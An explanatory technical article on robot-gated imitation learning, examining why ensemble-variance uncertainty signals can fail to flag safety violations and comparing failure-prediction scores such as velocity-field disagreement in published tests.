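# Safety violations that a robot's uncertainty estimate does not flag, and what they cost its learning

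## What is a robot's uncertainty estimate for when it learns from intervention?

Imitation learning trains a robot to do a task by copying an expert. The expert, usually a person, performs the task while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the action that followed each one. A learning algorithm then fits a function, in most current work a neural network, that maps sensor readings to actions. Roboticists call this function a policy, or the novice policy while it is still in training. Many experiments replace the human expert with a trained network or a hand-written control law, which can supply an action at every time step.

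Some robots keep learning after the demonstrations end. The robot attempts the task, a human takes control when the attempt goes badly, and the human's actions during this intervention become new training data. If nobody watches the robot all the time, it needs an internal signal to determine when to call the human. Engineers commonly use an uncertainty estimate, which they get by training several copies of the policy and measuring how much their proposed actions differ.

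### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

Copying an expert resembles ordinary supervised learning, with situations as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, except that a policy's output changes its next input. If a car steers slightly too far left, its view of the road changes slightly, and after a few such errors it may be somewhere the expert never drove.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how mistakes can compound. If a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, the expected number of mistakes in a run of T steps can grow as T²ε, because errors affect later states. Without that effect, the number would be about Tε. With ε at one in a thousand and runs of 100 steps, the policy could make as many as 10 mistakes per run instead of 0.1. The quadratic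 growth does occur in some problems, so a better proof could not rule it out.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help much. In one of their tests, the novice learned to play *Super Mario Bros.* from a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so no demonstration showed Mario standing right against one. The novice often got stuck there, however much data it had.

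Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects expert labels for the states that the novice itself reaches. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a novice on the recordings. The novice then acts, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the existing data, retrains the novice on all of it and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor novice does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

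Under the paper's assumptions, the extra cost now grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, but if recovery is impossible, as after a collision, u can be as large as T and the advantage over plain copying disappears.

Ross and colleagues counted falls per lap in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy copied from demonstrations did not improve with more laps of data, while the DAgger policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. Whenever it fell in earlier rounds, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track, which nobody can do for a real car.

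### Who decides when the human takes over

DAgger also requires a human expert to name the right action while the learned policy is driving. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this makes the labels less accurate, because people steer by feedback, and a driver whose steering wheel works only some of the time, or not at all, starts to overcorrect.

Kelly and colleagues propose human-gated learning as an alternative. The human watches the novice drive, takes control when the car enters a state that looks unsafe, guides it back and then returns control. The computer records labels only during these takeovers. The researchers tested the scheme on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave around, starting from 10,000 demonstrated actions and adding about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated novice left the road and hit cars less often than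 a novice trained with DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because the drivers' labels got worse as the novice's share of control grew.

The method requires a person to watch the robot constantly, so each person can supervise only one robot. Kelly and colleagues concede that it does not suit tasks where the human cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

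In robot-gated learning, the robot applies a test at each step, the switch-to-human rule, and calls the human only if the test is positive. Between calls, the human can do other work or look after other robots. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines the remaining burden on the human as B = C · (L + I), where C is the expected number of switches to human control per run, L is the time lost in switching over and back, and I is the expected number of actions the human performs per intervention. Five calls, each with 10 steps of switching time and 20 steps of correction, give a burden of 150 steps. *LazyDAgger* (2021) had already proposed the number of switches as a measure of burden, since every interruption burdens the human even when the correction is short. The formula has no term for trust, though the arrangement depends on it, because a human who has looked away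 has to assume that nothing is wrong unless the robot calls.

Human gating remains common in 2026. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), which trains a robot to fold clothes, an operator monitors each attempt and takes over when the state is unsafe, unstable or clearly poor. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) uses the same arrangement for robot hands, and blends from the robot's last command to the operator's over two seconds so that the fingers do not jerk. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which builds an automatic replacement for the operator's judgement, observes that current reinforcement-learning systems with human takeover still generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to intervene. Freeing the operator from watching is therefore as much a goal as it was in 2018, and any robot-gated system needs a signal to decide when to intervene in the operator's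 place.

### Ensemble variance

The longest-used uncertainty signal in this line of work comes from an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks should output similar actions where the data determine the right action, but their outputs can differ elsewhere.

Let M be the number of networks, D the number of components in an action (steering and throttle, say) and $\mu_{m,d}(s)$ the value that network m proposes for component d in state s. With $\bar\mu_d(s)$ as the average over the networks, the ensemble variance is

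$$v(s)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_{m,d}(s)-\bar\mu_d(s)\bigr)^2 .$$

Hoque and colleagues use this form, which averages the variances of the components. Kelly and colleagues instead take the length of the vector of component variances, which ranks states in much the same way.

In a made-up example, five networks propose steering values of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, which have an average of 0.10 and a variance of 0.0002. In another state they propose −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is still 0.10, so the car would steer the same way, but the variance is 0.132, 660 times as large. The variance calculation uses only the networks' proposals, not the expert's action or the position of any obstacle.

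The recipe for the networks follows Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, who recommend five of them by default. They found that random starting weights and a random order of the training examples produce enough variety, and that giving each network its own random resample of the data made results worse. (ThriftyDAgger resamples anyway.) In their full method every network predicts a variance of its own besides its mean, and the total becomes

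$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 .$$

The first of the two terms is noise in the data, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. An expert who swerves left on some days and right on others leaves a spread that more recording will not remove. The second term is the disagreement between networks, which stands in for epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of data. Robot-gated systems mostly keep only the second term, with networks that each output a single action. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe this shortcut as a common heuristic and found that it worked less well than learning the noise term too.

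*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) gave evidence for the distinction between epistemic uncertainty and noise by training vision networks on increasingly large subsets of their data. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the subsets grew and rose on images unlike the training set, while the noise estimate stayed roughly constant. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore suited to deciding when a robot should call for help, because an intervention is useful where more data would change the policy.

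More data, however, reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it covers the situations the robot is uncertain about. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places, where all the training examples come from the first and a hidden fact determines the right answer in the second. More examples from the first place don't reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single example from the second removes it. Similarly, in imitation learning, another hundred laps down the middle of the road teach a robot little about recovering from the verge, whereas an intervention on the verge provides the missing data. Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can depend more on how the networks were trained than on how much remains unknown, so ensemble variance is best treated as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

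### Four outcomes of a switch-to-human rule

A robot-gated system compares the variance with a threshold and makes a request when the variance crosses it. The value of the request depends on what the novice would have done without it, which gives four cases.

| | Novice would have acted acceptably | Novice would have committed a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Request for help | False alarm | Correct request |
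| No request | Correct silence | Missed violation |

A safety violation here is an action or state that breaks a safety requirement, such as colliding or leaving the road. It differs from a deviation, which is any novice action that differs from the expert's by more than a set tolerance. Overtaking on the left where the expert would have gone right is a large deviation but may be safe.

A false alarm immediately wastes the human's attention, while a missed violation may damage the robot or whatever it hits. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the same point about counting interventions: fewer interventions save effort, but withholding help the robot needed can undermine safety. The errors also differ in how easily anyone can count them. When the robot requests help, the human takes control, so the novice's own action never happens and an outsider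 can only estimate whether the request was necessary. A missed violation actually occurs, but there may be no expert action on record because no human was in control.

### The EnsembleDAgger rule

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer added this kind of uncertainty to DAgger as a safety measure. Their first version, *DropoutDAgger* (2017), ran one network many times with random parts switched off, and let the novice act only if enough of the resulting actions were close to the expert's. Their *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) used an ensemble instead and split the test in two. At every step, the procedure runs as follows.

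1. The ensemble processes the current observation and returns the mean and the variance of its members' actions.
2. The expert supplies the action it would take.
3. The rule computes the squared distance between the novice's mean action and the expert's action.
4. If the distance is at most τ and the variance is at most χ, the novice's mean action goes to the motors. Otherwise the expert's action does.

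The expert's action enters the dataset either way, and the novice retrains on the enlarged set after each round. The paper calls the two conditions the discrepancy rule and the doubt rule, but "distance test" and "variance test" are easier to keep apart. Setting τ to infinity leaves only the variance test, and setting χ to infinity leaves only the distance test, which is the idealised form of an earlier method, SafeDAgger.

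Why should agreement among networks have anything to do with safety? The answer in *EnsembleDAgger* is a chain of five assumptions:

- Experts avoid failure and rarely go near it, so states unlike those in their demonstrations are likely to lie closer to danger.
- The novice's variance measures unfamiliarity, so it can stand in for closeness to failure without any model of the environment.
- To limit the chance of failure, the executed action must stay within some distance of the expert's.
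- That distance ought to depend on the state, with less room for error near danger. A car beside a wall can afford less of a swerve than one on an open road.
- The permitted distance should therefore shrink as the variance grows.

This implies a smooth curve from variance to permitted distance, but someone would have to tune the curve's shape, so the paper uses two fixed thresholds instead. The paper also assumes that the expert has one main way of acting in each state. The method depends almost entirely on the first assumption, which is reasonable for a driver who keeps well clear of walls but, as the paper acknowledges, weaker where the task itself leads close to danger.

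#### The pendulum

In the first experiment, the novice must bring an inverted pendulum to rest with a motor of limited strength. The state has only two numbers, angle and angular velocity, so one can map every state in which a given rule lets the novice act. The expert is a control law, and the novice is an ensemble of ten networks.

For a fair comparison, the novice could act in the same fraction of states under either test, and that fraction grew from round to round. The variance test let it act near states the expert had already labelled, while the distance test let it act in scattered states. A novice that has learned nothing about a region still produces an action there, and in places this action happens to match the expert's. The distance between the two actions is then near zero, so the test lets the novice act, often in dangerous states. Under the variance test, the novice moved the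 pendulum to the edge of the familiar states before the expert took over, and it ended up able to stabilise the pendulum alone from many more starting states than under the distance test.

That comparison rests on maps of three rounds. A second comparison, with thresholds fixed in advance, counted failures over 30 repetitions of six rounds. A failure meant that the pendulum reached a state from which even the expert could not recover it. The variance test, with χ at 0.001, produced no failures. The distance test produced failures at both settings tried, 0.1 and 0.05, with fewer failures but slower learning at the stricter setting. The variance test may have had fewer failures partly because it was stricter, since the distance tests let the novice act in a region many times larger. But the novice also learned faster under the variance test, which strictness alone would not explain.

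#### HalfCheetah

The second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 18 observed quantities and six motor commands. The expert was a network trained by reinforcement learning, and the novice was an ensemble of five, a smaller number chosen to save computing time. Each of the seven rounds added one run of at most 100 steps. Each test was tried at five thresholds, and every setting was repeated 100 times. One score was recorded for the novice running alone and another for the novice and expert together during training.

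For the same loss in the joint score, the variance test alone produced a better novice than the distance test alone. Using both tests together was always more cautious and raised the joint score, but it produced a better novice than the variance test alone at only one of the five settings, and only slightly. HalfCheetah has no strict definition of a safety violation, so the joint score is used as a stand-in, on the reasoning that a run with a high score has probably avoided bad states. Of the two experiments, only the pendulum one includes a count of failures.

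The case for variance in 2018 was good, because a test that ignores the expert's action had outperformed a test based on that action, both in a small problem that can be inspected completely and in a larger one.

### What is left when the expert is absent

In both experiments the expert was a program that returned an action at every step, so both tests could always run. A human who has looked away supplies no action, so the distance test has nothing to compare with the novice's action. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reflects this in its definitions. The function that triggers a request takes the state and the robot's action as inputs, and the function that determines whether the human should continue also takes the human's action, which is available because the human is then in control. Robot-gated systems therefore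 use the distance test mainly to end interventions. SafeDAgger trains a network to predict the distance when the expert's action is unavailable, and ThriftyDAgger adds a learned estimate of risk, but a robot that relies on the EnsembleDAgger rule without its expert has only the variance test.

The missing distance test can change the outcome only when the networks agree, because if the variance is above χ, the expert takes over whatever the distance is. When the networks agree, the test stops actions that differ from the expert's. Suppose five copies of a driving policy all propose to continue straight towards a stopped lorry. If an expert is supplying actions, the distance between "straight on" and "brake" is large, so the expert's action goes to the motors. Without an expert, only the variance can trigger a request for help, and it is close to zero, so the car drives on.

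## Why can variance stay low while the robot commits a violation?

Cai and colleagues show an example in MetaDrive, a simulator in which a learned policy drives a car through heavy traffic. They recorded one drive by a novice policy and one by a more proficient policy, and plotted the ensemble variance minus the threshold above which the robot asks for help. At step B, the car in front suddenly turns right and the expert takes over. The variance is below the threshold, so a robot that relied on it would have missed the violation and not asked for help. At step D, the variance rises above the threshold on a bend, but this is a false alarm, and the expert leaves the policy in control because it can take the bend without a collision.

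This evidence is thin. The paper uses the two drives to motivate a rival method and doesn't count how often either mismatch occurs. The plotted curves are also running averages over 20 steps, which can flatten a short spike. The paper lists a threshold of 0.001 for its five-network ensemble in MetaDrive. If the variance jumped to 0.01 for one step and was near zero for the other 19, the average would be 0.0005. That is below the threshold, so the plot would show no request, even though a rule applied at every step would have made one.

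The figure also labels the expert as human, although the paper reports no experiments with people. The expert in its experiments is a network trained for 20 million steps. In the human-gated phase, this network takes over whenever the squared distance between its action and the novice's exceeds a tolerance. If the same network supervised the two plotted drives, the takeover at step B shows only that the novice's action differed from the network's by more than the tolerance. Cai and colleagues call it a safety violation but describe no collision. Their appendix maps requests for help along a toy road, but step B cannot have happened there because that road has no other traffic.

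### What the variance leaves out

A stronger reason to expect missed violations comes from algebra. Take one component of the action, say steering, and let $a_m$ be the value that network m proposes, $\bar a$ the average over the M networks and $a^*$ the expert's value. Each network's error has two parts:

$$a_m-a^*=(a_m-\bar a)+(\bar a-a^*).$$

Now square both sides and average over the networks. The cross term is $2(\bar a-a^*)$ times the average of $(a_m-\bar a)$, and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. This leaves

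$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (a_m-a^*)^2=(\bar a-a^*)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (a_m-\bar a)^2 .$$

The networks' mean squared distance from the expert's action equals the squared distance of their average action from the expert's, plus their variance. This holds for each component of an action, and therefore for the average over components. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) derives it line by line, including for weighted averages. The identity is exact, but it requires squared error and an ensemble that outputs the mean of its members.

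The variance is the only one of these quantities a robot can calculate without knowing the expert's action. Suppose five networks output steering values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, which is almost straight ahead, while the expert would swerve at −0.60. The average is 0.02 and the variance is 0.00004, one twenty-fifth of the threshold in MetaDrive. The squared error of the average is 0.62² = 0.3844, almost ten thousand times the variance. If the expert had also wanted to steer at 0.02, the error would have been zero, but the variance would have been the same.

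False alarms like step D also fit the identity. If the networks propose −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the expert would steer at 0.10, their variance is large but their average is exactly right.

Statisticians normally use the identity to explain why averaging helps. If the members' mean error is fixed, more disagreement means a more accurate average. A robot-gated system instead treats disagreement as a warning, which works only if the average is far from the expert's action mainly where the members disagree. This may well be true in a given task, but it has to be checked empirically because the identity doesn't support it.

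Even an exact copy of the expert can be unsafe. The network expert in MetaDrive succeeds in only 84% of test drives, so a novice could have zero variance and zero distance from the expert and still fail in the other 16%.

### Wrong actions that pass the variance test

Better evidence from robots comes from *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026), which used the EnsembleDAgger rule as a baseline on three simulated robots: an arm that pushes an object, a two-legged runner that moves along on its head, and a six-legged walker. The expert, a trained network, supplied an action at every step, so both the distance test and the variance test were active. The novice could act only if the standard deviation of its ten proposed actions was at most 0.1.

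Kobayashi tested the rule with two distance thresholds. With a loose threshold of 1, the robots often carried out actions unlike the expert's, and their scores fell sharply during data collection. With a strict threshold of 0.1, they mostly carried out the expert's actions, and their scores stayed high. The limit on the standard deviation was the same in both settings, so every harmful novice action in the loose setting was within that limit. Only the strict distance test, which needs the expert's action, kept the robots close to the expert.

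The result shows a drop in score, which is not a safety violation. The limit was also loose, since a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to a variance of 0.01, ten times the threshold in MetaDrive. A stricter limit might have stopped some of the bad actions. Kobayashi remarks that engineers can hardly set this threshold in advance, because nobody knows how far apart networks with different starting weights will end up. His ten policies also share all their layers except the last, and this sharing may have kept their proposals close together.

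Kobayashi then tried the loose setting on a real four-legged robot that had to scoop up three balls with a net under its body while a person steered it through its camera. Early in the episodes, the robot kept control and made wrong movements. The operator had to deliberately exaggerate his commands to get control, and the abrupt switch then led to collisions, for instance with walls. Kobayashi does not report the spread of the proposed actions, but under the rule it must have been within the limit whenever the robot was in control. He stopped after one trial because the task was too burdensome for the operator.

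### Members that learn from the same data

The most general explanation for why several networks agree on a wrong action is that they have too much in common, usually both their architecture and the demonstrations they learn from. If the demonstrations never show a car cutting in, none of the networks has learned to brake for one.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, explains that an ensemble with highly correlated members gives narrow uncertainty estimates even if the prediction they share is inaccurate. It also points out that computing an ensemble's disagreement involves no comparison between the new input and the training inputs. Engineers therefore have to check for each system whether the members diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

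Image classifiers trained on the same data can disagree less than those trained on different data, even when they are wrong just as often. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compared groups of networks with the same architecture, all of which were wrong on about 68% of test images. Two networks with different training data disagreed on about 70% of the images. Two that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of the examples, disagreed on about 59%, so less of their error showed up as disagreement. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found the same tendency by counting the images that only one classifier of a pair gets right. Pairs that differ only in their starting weights have few such images, and the number grows as the training methods diverge.

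ThriftyDAgger's resampling of the data should help a little, but it can't add situations that nobody recorded. A standard resample, drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset, contains about 63% of the distinct examples, all from the same demonstrations.

These numbers also give some support for using disagreement to estimate errors. For the classifiers with different training data, the rate of disagreement was within two percentage points of the error rate, so one could estimate the error rate without the right answers. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) argues that this depends on calibration, which is how closely the networks' stated confidence matches how often they are right. In its tests, calibration got worse as disagreement increased, and markedly worse on images from a different source. Checking calibration also requires the right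 answers, which are enough to count the errors directly. For a robot, the right answers are the expert's actions, which it doesn't have between interventions.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that no estimate of this kind can capture all epistemic uncertainty. They divide a model's expected error into noise, variance and bias, where bias is the error left after averaging over all possible training sets and training runs. An ensemble's disagreement omits the bias. It also captures only part of the variance, because the networks are trained on the same data, so their disagreement reflects the effect of the random start but not the effect of which examples were collected.

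Their demonstration uses an ensemble that learns a curve with one input and one output. On the left, the curve oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise; on the right, the curve is simple but the data are noisy. Regularisation, the part of training that favours smooth functions, keeps the networks from fitting the oscillations, so they all miss the curve on the left in a similar way. The estimated epistemic uncertainty stays low there, and the error appears in the noise estimate instead. Robot-gated systems that omit the noise estimate therefore lack this sign of the error too. Including it would help only partly, because a network learns its noise estimate from its errors on the training data, which don't cover places the robot has never visited.

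One could measure shared errors in robots quite directly. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines the average wrong agreement as the share of pairwise comparisons in which two models give the same wrong answer. In its example, five models label three images, which makes 30 comparisons. Both models give the same wrong label in 12 of them, so the value is 0.4. For robots, one would count pairs of networks whose actions lie close together but far from the expert's. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Kobayashi reports such a figure, so shared data is a plausible cause of hidden errors in robots but has been measured as one only in classifiers.

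### Members that start from one pretrained model

Ensembles of large robot policies may have even less variety. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, study policies of 550 million to 6 billion parameters, which receive camera images and a written instruction and produce a series of movements. Training several from scratch would be too expensive, so they fine-tune one pretrained policy repeatedly on the same dataset, shuffled differently each time. Their standard ensemble has two members. Both start with the same weights, and therefore the same mistakes, so any difference between them must come from the shuffling.

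*Deep Ensembles* (2019), a study of image classifiers, gives an idea of how much two such networks might have in common. It expects a network whose weights are close to those of a reference network to make correlated predictions, and models this by changing a fraction of the reference network's answers at random. If there are C classes, the reference network has accuracy $a^*$ and its neighbour has accuracy $a$, the two disagree on a fraction

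$$d=\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}$$

of the inputs. With ten classes and accuracies of 80% and 78%, this comes to about 2.6%. The neighbour is wrong on 22% of the inputs, and on 19.5% it gives the same wrong answer as the reference network. Someone who looked only for disagreement would miss most of the errors.

This is a model of classifiers whose weights are very close, but fine-tuning can move a policy some distance from where it started. Römer and colleagues do not report how far their copies moved apart. Their uncertainty score, velocity-field disagreement, distinguished failures from successes better than the methods they compared it with, so the copies cannot have been interchangeable. Network size may be a separate problem. Jiménez and colleagues cite a finding by Fellaji and Pennerath that epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian networks can collapse as the networks get larger, contrary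 to expectation. The claim that a shared pretrained model causes missed violations is so far an argument, and no robot experiment has isolated that effect.

### Danger in familiar states

Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the variance test, which treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, "allows an arbitrarily large perturbation in sufficiently familiar states". A perturbation is a departure from the expert's action, and they note that it can lead the robot into unsafe states. They consider large departures unlikely, because a novice should have low variance only near its training data, where it has also learned what the expert does.

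That is reasonable if the expert does roughly the same thing each time. But suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left, with a steering value of −0.5, and half on the right, with +0.5. A network that minimises squared error learns the average action for each situation, which here is zero and steers the robot straight into the obstacle. All the networks have the same target, so with more demonstrations their outputs converge and the variance falls towards zero. A learned noise estimate would be about 0.25 and would reveal the problem, but the variance test does not use it. Menda and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the expert has one main way of acting.

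Their other caveat is that some environments have "bottleneck" states, where "the expert must frequently travel close to unsafe states" to reach the goal. A robot 60 centimetres wide that has to go through a 70-centimetre doorway has 5 centimetres to spare on each side. After a hundred demonstrations, the doorway is among the most familiar places in its training data, and its networks' outputs may differ by no more than a centimetre. More demonstrations reduce the variance, but the clearance stays the same, and if all the networks steer the robot 6 centimetres too far to the left, it hits the frame. The same error would be harmless in an open hall.

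Menda and colleagues call this a "conflation of safety and familiarity" and leave it for future work. They attribute the variance test's good results in their experiments to the assumptions about risk holding there, so the experiments cannot show how much damage a bottleneck would do. They also note that a suitable pair of thresholds could keep the robot safe in familiar states too, by limiting how far its action may be from the expert's, but this again requires an expert who supplies actions. Cai and colleagues similarly expect a variance-based robot to hold back its requests in frequently visited states, even if it acts differently from the expert. They do not separately measure the variance in such states.

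### Small changes in the input

Step B was perhaps not a very unusual input to the network, even though a sudden turn by the car ahead is uncommon in traffic.

The MetaDrive policy receives 259 numbers, of which 240 are distance readings like those of a laser scanner, with a range of 50 metres. The others describe the car and its route. If the readings are spaced evenly around the car, they are 1.5 degrees apart. Another car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres ahead takes up about 5 degrees, so it affects three or four readings. When that car begins to turn, those few numbers change a little and the other 255 or so hardly change at all, although the right action may have changed from driving on to braking hard.

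An ensemble can detect novelty because networks with different random starting weights respond somewhat differently to the altered readings, but if all the responses are small, the variance stays low. If the networks agreed before the change, and it moves each one's steering by between 0 and 0.02, their variance cannot exceed 0.0001, a tenth of the threshold. The rule therefore cannot distinguish a situation in which every network responds slightly from one in which no response is needed. This explanation of step B is an inference from the form of the input. Cai and colleagues did not test it, for example by altering the readings one at a time and recording how the networks reacted.

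A cue can also be lost before it reaches the ensemble. Kobayashi's ball-scooping robot uses a pretrained vision network to convert each camera image into 384 numbers, and all ten members work from these numbers, the robot's pose and a record of recent inputs. If all of this is identical for two scenes, each member makes the same proposal for both, whatever its weights. In tests of policies trained with Kobayashi's method, the robot picked up all three balls in 8 of 15 attempts. Most of the failures happened because the last ball was hidden behind the net and the robot moved as if it already had all three. These were incomplete tasks, not safety violations, and Kobayashi gives no variance for them, but more disagreement between the members could hardly have revealed a ball that was missing from the image.

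Römer and colleagues use the uncertainty at the start of a task to predict how hard it will be, but they acknowledge that some scenes may "look simple" and still be hard for the policy, for instance because the contact between objects is complicated. A camera image shows little about the friction between a gripper and a bowl.

### Violations that begin at an earlier step

Ensemble variance describes the actions proposed for the current step, but a collision can result from a decision made several seconds earlier. Cai and colleagues criticize earlier uncertainty-based methods for this and train their own signal, AIM, to account for later mistakes. They do not measure whether the variance rises before a violation or, if it does, how long before.

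The delay matters because a car may be unable to stop by the time the networks disagree. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, a car needs about 33 metres to stop. It travels another 30 metres if a human takes 1.5 seconds to look up and react, so a request for help has to come at least 63 metres before a stopped lorry. At that distance the road around the car is clear, and the networks are likely to agree on driving straight ahead. In MetaDrive the lorry would still be outside the 50-metre range of the distance readings. The networks might disagree strongly at 20 metres, when the lorry fills much of the view, but by then neither the human nor the policy can stop the car in time.

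Variance can flag some violations that build up over time. A car that drifts 2 centimetres towards the verge at each step will be a metre off course after 50 steps. The expert rarely visited that position, so the variance has a good chance of rising while there is still room to steer back. Ensembles are best suited to detecting this kind of gradual departure from the demonstrations. The car that approaches the lorry too fast, however, stays in its lane on a road that looks like the one in the demonstrations, so the variance can stay low.

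## How well do disagreement and novelty scores catch failures in tests?

Only tests can show how often the copies of a policy agree on a dangerous action. Most tests on robots count task failures rather than safety violations, and either can happen without the other. For example, a robot arm might fail its task by putting a bowl down beside the plate without breaking any safety requirement, or knock over a glass on the way and still get the bowl onto the plate.

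Disagreement scores, such as ensemble variance, measure how much the outputs of several copies of a policy differ. Novelty scores measure how far the current input is from the training data. Engineers can set the alarm threshold for either score using only successful attempts, so they don't have to make a robot fail on purpose to collect examples.

### Disagreement between two fine-tuned policies

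The large robot policies that Römer and colleagues study generate movements by flow matching. The policy starts from a block of random numbers and turns it into a series of movements in ten steps. At each step, a network takes in the camera images, the instruction and the unfinished movements, and outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which the numbers should change. Different starting numbers can lead to different movements, such as reaching around an obstacle from the left or the right. So if two copies of the policy produce different final movements, the cause may be chance rather than a lack of data.

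Velocity-field disagreement removes much of this effect by comparing the two copies at the same unfinished movements. The policy in control generates B candidate series of movements, and the second policy computes its own velocities at the same intermediate points. For an observation o, the score is

$$u(o)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{k}\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}\,\Delta s_k\,\bigl\|v^{(1)}_{s_k}(x^{(b)}_{s_k},o)-v^{(2)}_{s_k}(x^{(b)}_{s_k},o)\bigr\|^2 ,$$

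where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished movements), $x^{(b)}_{s}$ is candidate b at stage s, $v^{(1)}$ and $v^{(2)}$ are the two policies' velocities, and $\Delta s_k$ is the spacing between the stages compared. The weight s/(1−s) is 0.25 at s = 0.2 and 4 at s = 0.8, so a difference between nearly finished movements counts 16 times as much as one near the start. Römer and colleagues derive this weight from a theorem. For ideal velocity fields, the full integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' distributions of movements, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ.

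The first test measured how well uncertainty at the first camera image predicted a policy's success rate across ten simulated household tasks. It used a rank correlation that would be 1 if tasks with higher uncertainty always had lower success rates. For policies of 550 million, 900 million and 6 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for velocity-field disagreement. It was 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12 for the distance between the copies' final actions, the score in this test most similar to ensemble variance. Both scores did worse on the larger policies, but the three policies also differ in design, so size may not be the reason.

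### Four rival scores

Römer and colleagues compared their score with four others. They took two of these from FIPER, an earlier failure-prediction framework (2025) with the same first author, and tested them separately.

- **RND-OE** is a novelty score. It uses a fixed network with random weights and a second network that learns to predict the first one's outputs on the training data. The prediction error is small for familiar inputs and tends to grow for unfamiliar ones.
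- **ACE** measures how varied a single policy's proposals are. It draws many series of movements for the same observation, sorts the positions into the cells of a grid and computes the entropy, which is high if the positions are spread over many cells.
- **logpZO**, by Xu and colleagues, is a novelty score based on a normalizing flow, a network that maps data to random noise and back. Inputs far from the training data map to noise values that would be unusually large for ordinary inputs.
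- **STAC** measures whether a policy sticks to its plan. In one of the tests, the policy plans 16 movements, carries out 8 and plans again, so the last 8 of the old plan overlap with the first 8 of the new one. STAC compares the distributions of movements in the overlap.

STAC was designed to detect one type of failure, erratic behaviour, so it misses a policy that keeps to the same wrong plan. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) pairs STAC with a vision-language model that detects a lack of progress.

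### How many failures the scores flagged

Römer and colleagues computed all five scores on the same attempts. For each task, they set the alarm threshold so that about nine in ten of a small set of successful attempts stayed below it throughout. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed attempts that raise an alarm and the share of successful attempts that do not. A score that always or never raises an alarm gets 50%.

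Velocity-field disagreement averaged 72% over three test settings, 8 percentage points more than logpZO, the next best. Its results differed greatly between settings. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of failed attempts flagged, and the second is the share of successful attempts flagged by mistake.

| Score | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 38% / 11% | 92% / 34% | 60% / 13% |
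| logpZO | about 19% / 13% | 99% / 63% | 90% / 51% |
| RND-OE | 15% / 14% | 99% / 65% | 98% / 60% |
| ACE | 23% / 14% | 75% / 25% | 22% / 15% |
| STAC | 13% / 3% | 65% / 25% | 4% / 17% |

(The share of Push-T failures that logpZO flagged is worked out from its balanced accuracy.)

In Push-T, a simulated agent has to push a T-shaped block into a marked area. The policy was tested in the same kinds of situations it was trained on. Disagreement reached a balanced accuracy of 64%, while the other four scores reached between 50% and 55%, which is close to guessing. The policy failed in about 160 of 200 attempts, and disagreement missed 62% of those failures, or around 99. Some of the alarms were also due more to the threshold than to the score, since even a score unrelated to the outcome would have flagged about a tenth of the failures.

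The Push-T policies were small and trained from scratch, so limited variety among copies of a large pretrained model cannot explain these misses. The policies may have learned the same wrong thing from the same 50 demonstrations, which would explain the failures, but Römer and colleagues did not check how similar the two policies' errors were.

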